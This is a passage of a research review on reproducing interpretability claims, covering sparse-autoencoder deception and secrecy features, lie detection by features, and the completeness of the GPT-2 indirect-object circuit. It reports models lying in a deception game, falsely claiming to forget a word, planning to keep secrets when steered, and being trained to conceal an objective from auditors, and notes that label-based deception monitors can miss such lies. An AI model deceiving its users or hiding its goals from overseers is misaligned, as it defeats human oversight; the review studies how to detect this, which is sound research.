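When Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published their study in May 2024, researchers had mostly applied sparse autoencoders to small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. The team trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the remaining variance, up to 35%, could hold information that no feature captures. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

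The study's section on deception and power-seeking presents features for self-improving AI, influence and manipulation, treacherous turns, biding one's time, and secrecy. Many of the passages printed for these features are about people, such as a character who has waited years for revenge. When the researchers set the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed value, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret.

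In another test, they asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. It replied that it had, although this kind of model cannot erase a word from its input. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they set this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model output the word and explained that it could not forget. Setting a feature for openness and honesty to a high value also produced an accurate answer.

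Both tests are evidence that changing a feature can change deceptive behaviour, at least on the prompts shown. The second also suggests a problem with using features as a lie detector. The feature that caught the researchers' attention during an untrue answer had a label about conflict, so someone monitoring only features with "deception" in their labels would have missed it.

There is much less evidence on how often these features are active when they should not be. Templeton and colleagues measured this for four simpler features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which they chose because their meanings were straightforward. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and noted that more abstract features were harder to assess in this way. Strong activations fitted the label well, but weak ones were less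 reliable. From the published plots, Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, concluded that he would trust a feature only above an activation level of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which few of its activations reached. He could set this threshold because Anthropic had published ratings across the whole range of activation.

Templeton and colleagues distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and wrote that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety". They also noted that their training text contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. This is a serious gap for a claim about deception in those conversations, since a feature can fail to carry over between ordinary text and chats, as Kissane's refusal feature did.

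Anthropic published a good deal about the study:

- the exact version of the model, the equations and the sizes of the dictionaries;
- the instructions for rating how well a feature matched its label;
- steering strengths for the examples shown;
- an online browser in which readers could click on a feature's number to see a larger, random sample of its activations.

Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer, citing safety and competition. It also kept the model's weights and the dictionaries private. Releasing even one feature's direction would have revealed something about the model's size, because it has exactly *D* entries.

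Outsiders could therefore read the passages and judge whether the labels fitted, but they could not measure activation rates or repeat a steering test unless Anthropic ran it for them. The random samples were an improvement on top examples alone, but they included only passages that activated the feature, so they could not show what share of honest text would activate it.

Outsiders could still try the method on another model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) did so with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using public dictionaries for all 32 of its layers. It reproduced the basic results but found that steering was fragile and that features with similar meanings were hard to tell apart. These findings are a reason for caution about the method, but they cannot confirm or refute a claim about any particular feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

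### Tests of labelled features in public dictionaries

Public dictionaries have let outsiders test features that someone else had labelled as deception. Two studies from 2025 used a dictionary from the interpretability company Goodfire to steer such features in Llama 3.3 70B, and their results seem to conflict.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) built a game in which a model secretly leads one team and can win by lying about it. All 38 models they tried lied at least once. In Llama 3.3 70B, they then adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, identity and concealment, from full suppression (−1) to full amplification (+1). Turning down a feature labelled as deception never stopped the model from lying. The steering tool seemed to work, because similar changes to a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

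Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told the model to focus on its own focusing and then asked whether it was conscious. They steered six features related to deception and roleplay, first one at a time and then in random groups of two to four. The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the groups, compared with 16% when they amplified them. They also steered the features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. The average truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified.

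| | DeLeeuw and colleagues | Berg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features steered | More than 100, mostly one at a time | Six, singly and in groups of two to four |
| Range of steering | −1 to +1 | −0.6 to +0.6 |
| Behaviour measured | Lying about a role in a game | Claims of consciousness; answers to TruthfulQA |
| Effect of suppression | The model still lied | More claims of consciousness; higher truthfulness than under amplification |

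At least one feature, labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", appears in both studies. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that the model lied when this feature was set to either extreme. Berg and colleagues found that suppressing it made claims of consciousness far more common.

Both findings can be correct, because the studies measured different behaviours. A model that repeats a misconception on TruthfulQA may be wrong about the facts, whereas a model that hides its role in a game has the correct answer in its instructions. The studies also steered over different ranges, and Berg and colleagues chose theirs because the features are most stable within it. Since the dictionary is public, a third team could run both tests on the same feature at the same strengths. Without a shared dictionary, nobody could be sure that the two studies had tested the same feature.

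Berg and colleagues suggest that, taken at face value, their result means the model may be roleplaying when it *denies* being conscious, though they do not claim that it is conscious. Their argument depends heavily on the features being labelled correctly. The result is striking if the features respond to the model's own dishonesty, but if they respond to fiction or to a guarded style of writing, suppressing them may just have changed the model's tone. They ran some useful controls, in which the same steering produced no claims of consciousness after three other kinds of prompt and had little effect on the model's willingness to write violent or toxic content. But the TruthfulQA scores compare suppression with amplification, so they do not by themselves show whether suppression made the model more truthful than usual or amplification made it less so. Steering unrelated features by the same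 amount would help separate these explanations.

DeLeeuw and colleagues' negative result is also weaker than it first appears. Suppressing three features at once did occasionally prevent lying, although it made the model much less coherent, and amplifying a feature for people who fall for tricks could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not. Many of their sample sizes were small, and they lost some records when a hosting service closed. They also used compressed versions of some models, which may have changed how active the features were. Steering may also have failed because models can resist it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrects itself in the middle of an answer after steering has pushed it off topic. It did so explicitly in only 3.8% of cases, so this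 is unlikely to explain why steering failed so consistently.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tested whether deception features are active when a model lies. They ran transcripts containing lies through Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. However, an appendix lists two of these mostly inactive features among those that were "consistently flagged", and it is unclear whether this means they were active or that the keyword search found them. Because the paper gives the features' numbers and Gemma Scope is public, a reader could settle this by running the transcripts again.

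Selecting features by their behaviour instead of their labels also has problems. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of part of a model from its input. The researchers gave a model a secret key and counted any answer that did not reveal the key as deceptive. They then steered features to six times their original strength, or to four times with the sign reversed, and kept the 112 that flipped an answer from one category to the other. Incoherent answers count as deceptive under this test, so a feature could be kept only because steering it made the model incoherent. The comparison groups, 100 random sets of ten features, appear to come from the same 112. If so, they cannot show how often an arbitrary feature would flip an answer. A reader with all the outputs could count how many of the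 flips were coherent lies.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that a few features switch almost completely on or off depending on whether the prompt asks for truthful or deceptive answers. Since the instructions differ along with the answers, these features might respond to the request to deceive rather than to the deception. Someone with the dictionary and prompts could check by testing the features on lies the model tells without being asked to. DeLeeuw and colleagues' second experiment has a similar weakness. They gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading and found that patterns of features separated answers that went ahead with a trade from refusals. Several of the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions", so they may have tracked only whether the answer contained a trade.

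If a paper claims that a feature can detect deception in use, it also matters whether the SAE dictionary improves on raw activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares lie detectors trained on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with detectors trained on SAE features from the same layer. The feature-based detectors generally did about as well or slightly worse, except in some tests where the pressure to lie involved harm. A paper that proposes a feature as a lie detector should therefore release the data needed to train a simple detector on raw activations for comparison.

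The most useful releases have let other people do work that the original researchers had not planned. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, as a test for auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released its weights, training data and interpretability tools. That release made possible a small follow-up study, *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession*. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) provides fuller records. Its public repository contains the plans registered before the experiments, the exact prompts, records of the runs and a map from each reported result to the files behind it, so a checker can trace one number without reconstructing the whole study.

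### Structure in networks that have learned nothing

Even with every artifact available, a reproducible feature may reveal little about what the model has learned. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs similar checks, in which researchers apply their whole method to a network that cannot contain the mechanism they are looking for.

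The paper's demonstration uses BERT, an early Google language model, with random weights in place of its trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and searched its activations for patterns that indicated whether each review was positive or negative. Several patterns correlated with the answer at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a simple probe predicted the answer with some success, although the network had learned nothing about films or language. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. A harder problem is an effect that is much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network. The paper also cites Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on random transformers and obtained features that looked interpretable.

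A plausible explanation is that a random network still responds differently to different words. A dictionary trained on it could contain a feature that is active on "lied", "secret" and similar words, and its top examples would look like those of a deception feature. If someone released that dictionary with the random weights and all the code, every other team could reproduce the examples and reasonably give the feature the same label, but their results would provide no evidence about deception by a trained model.

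A checker can test the feature against a baseline by training a second dictionary on a randomised version of the same network, labelling its features in the same way and seeing whether the trained model's feature does better. This requires the labelling procedure and the code and data used to train the original dictionary, not just the finished dictionary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends other comparisons, such as with partly trained versions of the model or versions with only some layers randomised, which can show where in the network or when in training the structure appears.

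Large dictionaries also make false discoveries more likely. If researchers search 65,000 features for differences between deceptive and honest answers, and none of the features is related to deception, about 3,250 will still pass a test at the 5% level by chance. A checker therefore needs to know how many features the researchers searched, and needs answers that weren't used in the search to test the features they picked.

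Even after a comparison with a random network, several explanations may fit the same evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this problem more fundamental than statistical error. A feature might be active on all the lies in a test because they are lies, because they occur in games, or because the model is under pressure. Released artifacts let other researchers design prompts that separate these explanations, but someone still has to think of the alternatives and test them.

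Checking such a feature also depends on what counts as deception. In the studies above, deception included hiding a role in a game, withholding a key and following an instruction to lie. Researchers need to see the prompts and scoring rules to dispute these definitions, though seeing them will not make everyone agree. Releasing artifacts also cannot show whether staged lies resemble the ones a model might tell unprompted. DeLeeuw and colleagues, whose game opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, acknowledge that their results therefore cannot support claims about spontaneous deception.

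## What is needed to check that a circuit is complete

Someone who claims that a circuit is the whole mechanism of a behaviour also claims that nothing outside the circuit contributes. A checker therefore has to test the parts of the model that the researchers left out as well as the parts they describe. The circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John shows how hard this is. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding circuits, calls this task the most replicated in the field, and the researchers who found the circuit published the tests that it failed.

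### The circuit for indirect objects

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls the task indirect-object identification. In the example, John gives the drink, so he is the subject, and Mary, the right answer, is the indirect object. The researchers generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, with names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a list of 20 common words.

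They scored each answer by comparing two logits, the raw numbers that a model computes for each possible next word before it converts them to probabilities:

score = logit("Mary") − logit("John").

GPT-2 small's logit difference between the right and wrong names averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The model assigned the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of the prompts.

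The model has 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find the heads that affect the score, and sorted the 26 they found into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at each position which word came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route |
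| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

To run the circuit on its own, the researchers replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages over a set of reference prompts. These prompts used the same templates but three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. The averages preserve what the reference prompts have in common, such as that a name should come next, and erase what varies, such as which name it should be.

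Wang and colleagues left GPT-2 small's MLP layers, which process the information at each position separately, in place throughout. The model cannot do the task without the MLP layers after the first, so even a perfect result would show only that no other attention heads are involved.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the average score of whatever is left running. For any set *K* of heads, *C*∖*K* is the circuit without those heads and *M*∖*K* is the model without them. Wang and colleagues define three criteria:

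- **Faithfulness:** |F(C) − F(M)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset *K* of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head *v* in the circuit there is some set *K* of other heads in it for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The circuit was fairly faithful. Its score differed from the model's by 0.46, and it achieved 87% of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, differed by only 0.1. The simpler circuit would look better if faithfulness were the only test.

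Completeness is meant to expose circuits that are faithful but leave out part of what the model can use. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour, and researchers find only one. Their circuit is perfectly faithful. But if they remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still produces the behaviour through the other mechanism. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, the score fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

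Minimality guards against the opposite mistake of including heads that do nothing. A backup head has little effect while the name movers are working, so the researchers had to remove other heads first to see what it did. The smallest effect they found was about 1% of the model's score. Minimality is fairly easy to demonstrate because it needs only one suitable set *K* per head, while completeness has to hold for every possible set. An appendix lists a suitable set for each of the 26 heads.

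### Sixty-seven million subsets

A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶, or 67,108,864, subsets. Wang and colleagues considered it infeasible to test them all, so they sampled subsets in three ways. They removed random sets of heads, whole groups such as all the name movers, and sets built up one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible.

The random sets and the whole groups produced only small gaps, which suggested the circuit was complete. The targeted search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The sets that produced these large gaps mixed heads from different groups, and the researchers could not explain what the circuit was missing. If they had stopped after the first two kinds of sampling, they could have honestly reported that the circuit was complete.

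The search code is part of the evidence, and a prose description may not be an adequate substitute. The main text of Wang and colleagues' paper describes the targeted search as maximising the gap between circuit and model. The pseudocode in an appendix instead takes ten random candidates at each step and picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score. The two procedures could find different sets of heads. Another appendix gives the circuit a score of 2.62 with no heads removed, although 87% of the model's score of 3.56 is about 3.10. Different prompts might explain the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues released the code for all their experiments, so a reader can at least look there for an explanation.

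An exhaustive test may now be feasible for a circuit of this size. Testing every subset on 100 prompts, with one run each for the circuit and the model, would take about 13 billion runs, or about 16 days at 10,000 runs a second. But each extra head doubles the number of runs, so a circuit of 36 heads would take more than 40 years at the same speed.

A paper can also report "completeness" after testing a single subset. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

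completeness = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)),

where F(∅) is the score with everything ablated and the ideal value is 0. This is Wang and colleagues' comparison for the one case in which *K* is the entire circuit, rescaled. It would catch a second, independent mechanism. It would probably miss the backup heads if the researchers had left them out of the circuit, because removing the whole circuit also removes the S-inhibition heads, which tell the backups which name to avoid. A reader who sees only the word "completeness" and a number close to 0 cannot tell which test the researchers ran.

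An incomplete circuit can still yield correct predictions about the model's behavior. This circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, so Wang and colleagues expected the model to make more errors when both names were repeated. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A sentence that mentioned John a third time instead caused no such problem. Anyone with the model and the prompts can check this result without ablation code.

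### How the score changes with the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much the figure of 87% depends on the way Wang and colleagues measured it. They identified six choices that anyone who tests a circuit by ablation has to make:

- how finely to divide the model into components;
- whether to ablate whole components, the connections between them or entire paths;
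- what to put in place of the original activations;
- at which token positions to do so;
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then varied several of these choices for the indirect-object circuit, along with the prompts and how the score was calculated.

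| Change | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only when ablating whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position, ignoring those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
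| Put the repeated name first ("John and Mary") instead of second | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing the average scores | Substantially higher |

A score above 100% is also a bad sign, because it means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the model does. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. The most troubling result came when Miller and colleagues ran the test that best matched this description, on individual connections, and the circuit no longer behaved like the model.

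The order of averaging can change the result substantially. Suppose the model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average score by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. In the real data, some individual prompts gave values in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, which a single average hides.

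Better measurement would not remove all of this variation, because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position. Setting its activations to zero destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation. It does not belong when the activations are instead replaced with those from another input, because the positions are the same and nothing changes. Earlier work had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, and three automatic search methods had failed to recover it in full. When Miller and colleagues defined the right answer using the same ablation as the search methods, all three recovered it perfectly.

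Replacement activations can also supply the information that a circuit is supposed to compute. *FlyHack* (2026) tested vision models whose wiring follows a map of connections in a brain, looking for small sets of connections that could reproduce a model's response to moving patterns. When everything else was set to zero, no set of up to 60 connections was enough in any of ten models. When everything else was replaced with averages from the same stimulus, a median of 4.5 connections was enough in 16 of 20 cases. But only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from the model's light receptors to the part that reads out the direction of motion, so the averages had supplied the missing information.

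### From a list of heads to a testable claim

A list of 26 heads is therefore not enough to test the claim, even when the model is public. The table below, based on these results, lists what a checker needs and how specific each item has to be.

| Artifact | What it has to specify |
|---|---|
| Circuit | Connections and token positions as well as heads |
| Ablation code | The replacement values, and whether they apply to whole heads or single connections |
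| Reference data | The prompts behind each average and how the code groups them |
| Test prompts | Templates, word lists and the order of the names |
| Metric | The order of averaging, with a score for each prompt |
| Subsets | Every set of heads removed, the search code and its random seeds |
| Model | The exact weights and the numerical precision |

Precision is on the list because rounding can look like a real difference. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, rewrote a network in a mathematically equivalent form and at first found a large discrepancy between the two versions, but low-precision arithmetic had caused it. Results can also differ when software libraries implement the same step differently.

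Most of these artifacts exist for the indirect-object circuit. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, and Wang and colleagues printed their templates and released their code. This openness helped outsiders find weaknesses in the work that might have gone unnoticed if the circuit had been less well documented.

### Comparing one circuit with another

A second team could also try to replicate a circuit by searching for it independently and comparing the results. Whether the replication counts as a success depends on how the team searches and what it compares.

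Small changes to a search can produce different circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) tests ACDC, an automatic method that works backwards through a model and discards connections that have little effect. The researchers changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer, and the resulting circuits varied substantially. A team that found a different circuit from the published one might only have numbered the heads differently.

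Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a similar problem in how circuits are compared. They trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs, then tested whether an ordinary version and a version with 75% of its weights fixed at zero used the same circuit. They listed the ten heads with the most connections in each version's circuit and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two lists. On proofs that both versions got right, the similarity was 0.67, about what two lists of ten have when they share eight heads.

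However, many heads had the same number of connections, and the code broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the similarity fell to 0.03, although the circuits had not changed. A reader with only the two published lists would have had no reason to suspect that one line of code had produced most of the overlap.

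Large circuits can also overlap heavily by chance. Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit repeatedly from the same network and found similarities of 0.78 to 0.80 between groups of connections, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. They recommend that papers report details including the extraction rule, the pruning threshold, the tie-breaking method and a random baseline.

They removed the components that were in the circuit for combined proofs but not in the circuits for the simpler proofs inside them. In the sparse network, accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed at 99.5% or above. This result supports the claim that these components matter for combining proofs, even though the claim that two networks share a circuit did not hold up.

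Errors in a published circuit can spread when later researchers treat it as the correct answer for testing other methods. *CircuitKIT* checks six search methods against the known heads of the indirect-object circuit, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores a method for finding backup heads by whether it recovers the eight on Wang and colleagues' list. Wang and colleagues chose those eight using a 2% cut-off that they called arbitrary. The exact cut-off made little difference to their circuit, but a method that found a real ninth backup head would now score lower for finding it.

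### Certificates that a solver can check

All the tests so far rely on samples of prompts or subsets. A stronger kind of artifact is a certificate, a formal statement about a circuit that a computer program called a solver can prove or refute. The authors declare a domain *D*, which is the set of inputs that the statement covers. To prove that circuit *C* always makes the same decision as a simple written rule *P*, the solver searches for a counterexample:

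an input *x* in *D* for which C(x) ≠ P(x).

If a verifier can show that no counterexample exists, the claim is proved for the whole domain. If one exists, the verifier returns the input that breaks the claim.

Somani applied this to circuits that decide whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, the solver verified the circuit directly on all 128 possible inputs. At the scale of GPT-2 small, the mathematics of attention made the circuits too hard to encode. Somani therefore changed the model, removing its normalisation layers and replacing an attention head with a short program. The result was a circuit with three connections and a proof covering 1,280 listed prompts. The proof establishes four things:

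- the circuit chooses the right quotation mark on every prompt;
- changes to irrelevant parts of the prompt do not affect its choice;
- each connection is necessary, since removing it changes the choice on 640 prompts;
- the choice stays the same if every activation just before the output shifts by up to 0.01.

Running all 1,280 prompts would have been enough for the first of these, as Somani acknowledges. The last covers infinitely many small changes, which no amount of sampling could cover.

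A circuit can be formally proved correct and still be incomplete. Without its program head, Somani's circuit chose correctly on only 640 of the 1,280 prompts, no better than guessing. The full model still chose correctly on 1,256 with that head and one other removed. By Wang and colleagues' criterion, this large gap between circuit and model means the circuit is incomplete. Somani explicitly does not claim that the model lacks other mechanisms, that the original model worked this way, or that the circuit is right on prompts outside the list.

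Somani also made unsuccessful attempts to find a circuit for a similar task with brackets. One circuit was right on every prompt used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new prompts, and another was right on 255 of 256. The only circuit that made no mistakes on new prompts contained all 144 attention heads, so it explained little. The first dataset's 128 prompts were also just 16 prompts repeated eight times, a flaw that readers could have found only by seeing the dataset.

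A certificate suits a release rule because checking it can be much less work than producing it. Full verification at the scale of GPT-2 small took 67 seconds. Somani released the records for each prompt and archived the modified model with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that lets a checker confirm the file is the one in the proof.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, left the models unchanged but worked with small image classifiers. They required a circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the model's output for every image *z* in a small neighbourhood of the test images:

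‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ.

They searched for circuits in two ways, testing each candidate either on sampled images or with a solver. They then checked how many of the circuits found by sampling met the requirement throughout the neighbourhood. All the circuits found with the solver did.

| Images | Circuits from sampling that met the requirement | Average search time with sampling | Average search time with the solver |
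|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger, so the additional reliability mainly required more computing time. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current solvers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

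The paper also proves results about how small a circuit is, and distinguishes four grades of minimality. The strongest grade requires that no smaller circuit works. Removing components one at a time is a weak test of minimality because two components can cancel each other out. Removing either one then breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working, so neither was needed.

A further guarantee holds when the activations outside the circuit are replaced with any values they could take across a whole range of inputs, which addresses much of the sensitivity that Miller and colleagues found. But the circuit itself stays intact throughout, so a backup that takes over only when the circuit fails could go undetected. Like Somani's proof, these guarantees concern faithfulness and minimality and do not establish completeness.

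### Guarantees that hold under repeated testing

Statistical guarantees are weaker than proofs but work on larger models. They also address the common habit of checking a circuit's average score repeatedly, for example after every 100 prompts, and stopping when it is high enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that researchers fixed the number of prompts in advance, so if they stop this way, it will miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

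Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … for which

P(θ is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 0.95,

where θ is the true average score. Researchers can check as often as they like and stop whenever they want. In the simplest version, this flexibility is expensive. For scores between 0 and 1, the margin of error after 2,000 prompts is 0.070, compared with 0.030 if the researchers had fixed the number beforehand. A more elaborate version takes advantage of the fact that the scores vary little, and reduces the margin to about 0.005.

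Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Each circuit's score was the share of the model's normal performance restored by copying the circuit's activations from a normal run into a corrupted one. For the 13-head circuit, 102 prompts were enough to certify an average score of at least 90%, and 357 were enough for 95%.

The circuit of only the three name mover heads did almost as well, with an estimated score of 96% and a certificate for 90% after 110 prompts. Nobody thinks these three heads are the whole mechanism. They score well because their activations in the normal run already contain the results of all the earlier heads' computations. The method also counts any score above 100% as 100%, so it would hide the overshoot that Miller and colleagues observed. Asiaee is clear that the certificate concerns the accuracy of an estimate, not whether the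 chosen score captures the mechanism.

To check such a certificate, an outsider needs the distribution of prompts, the rule for choosing interventions, the exact score and the number of circuits the researchers tried before picking one. Asiaee's reporting checklist covers all four. If the researchers sampled likely failures more heavily as they went along, the outsider also needs the sampling code, because the analysis has to correct for the uneven sampling.

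Researchers could apply the same statistics to completeness by drawing random subsets of heads and measuring the gap for each. This would show how common large gaps are, but not how large the worst one is. If none of 3,000 random subsets of the indirect-object circuit had a large gap, they could say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of subsets do. Up to about 67,000 subsets could still have large gaps, like the ones Wang and colleagues found only by searching for them.

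## A rule that matches release to the claim

The published proposal closest to a graded release rule is about disclosure. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask authors who use causal language to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They ask nothing extra of authors who only describe what they observed. The requirement therefore depends on the strength of the claim, as it would under a graded release rule, but it has only two levels.

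### Lin and Liu's disclosure protocol

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before an experiment can single out one cause. For example, activation patching can show that a model uses a particular direction in its activations only if the patch does not open another route through the model. Lin and Liu describe a case where this went wrong. Makelov and colleagues patched what appeared to be the right direction for a known feature, and the output changed as expected. But activating a second direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change, so the effect, though real, did not show which direction was responsible.

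The protocol borrows from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect say early on why their data can reveal it. It has five requirements:

1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. The main text has a numbered section of identification assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
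4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusions change if it is violated, or state what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what would remain of their conclusions if key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu first audited ten well-known papers, and one person coded all of them. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a validation metric, such as a faithfulness score or the effect of an ablation, as if it established the causal claim, and three more did so in part. The other two kept the metric and the assumptions separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

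A second audit used two coders and covered 30 papers, and again no paper had a dedicated section. Lin and Liu counted 19 papers in which a metric stood in for an assumption when they resolved the coders' disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 when they resolved them against the papers. They measured agreement between the coders with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement, as it does for Krippendorff's alpha.

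| What the two coders judged | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Presence of a test that could falsify the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
| Metric used in place of an assumption | 77% | 0.43 |

The result of 0 out of 30 is weaker than it looks. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and type of method, and could hardly tell from these whether the main text had a section on assumptions. The audit of ten papers is better evidence because it searched the main texts, but Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately and do not present them as representative. They also argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, because it shows that papers do not state assumptions clearly enough for two readers to recognise them, but the coders could equally have disagreed because they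 had so little to read.

At least one of the codings seems too harsh. Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues' paper on the Mary and John circuit, and write that its authors never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. But the paper's completeness test was meant to expose such pathways, and Wang and colleagues published the failures it found. They did much of what the protocol requires without using its vocabulary.

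A paper could meet all five requirements without releasing any files. Readers can see from the stated assumptions where a claim might fail, but they need materials to check whether it does. Under the fourth requirement, authors must name a finding that would count against an assumption. A venue can then ask them to release whatever an outsider would need to look for that finding. In Makelov's case, that would be the patched direction, the patching code and the prompts.

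### What a checkable claim has to allow

Lee and colleagues set a broader standard that requires interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. They call a claim reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and the interpretation still holds on unfamiliar inputs, so rerunning the original code is not enough. A predictive claim includes a prediction of what the model will do under new conditions.

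Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and picks the masculine form. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and one neuron is active whenever the model picks the masculine. The neuron could be responding to the profession, which would be a bias, or to a man, which would not. No amount of data like the training data can separate these explanations, because they differ only on sentences about female doctors or about men in other jobs. Releasing the original prompts would let others reproduce the result, but they must be able to run the model on their own sentences to decide between the explanations.

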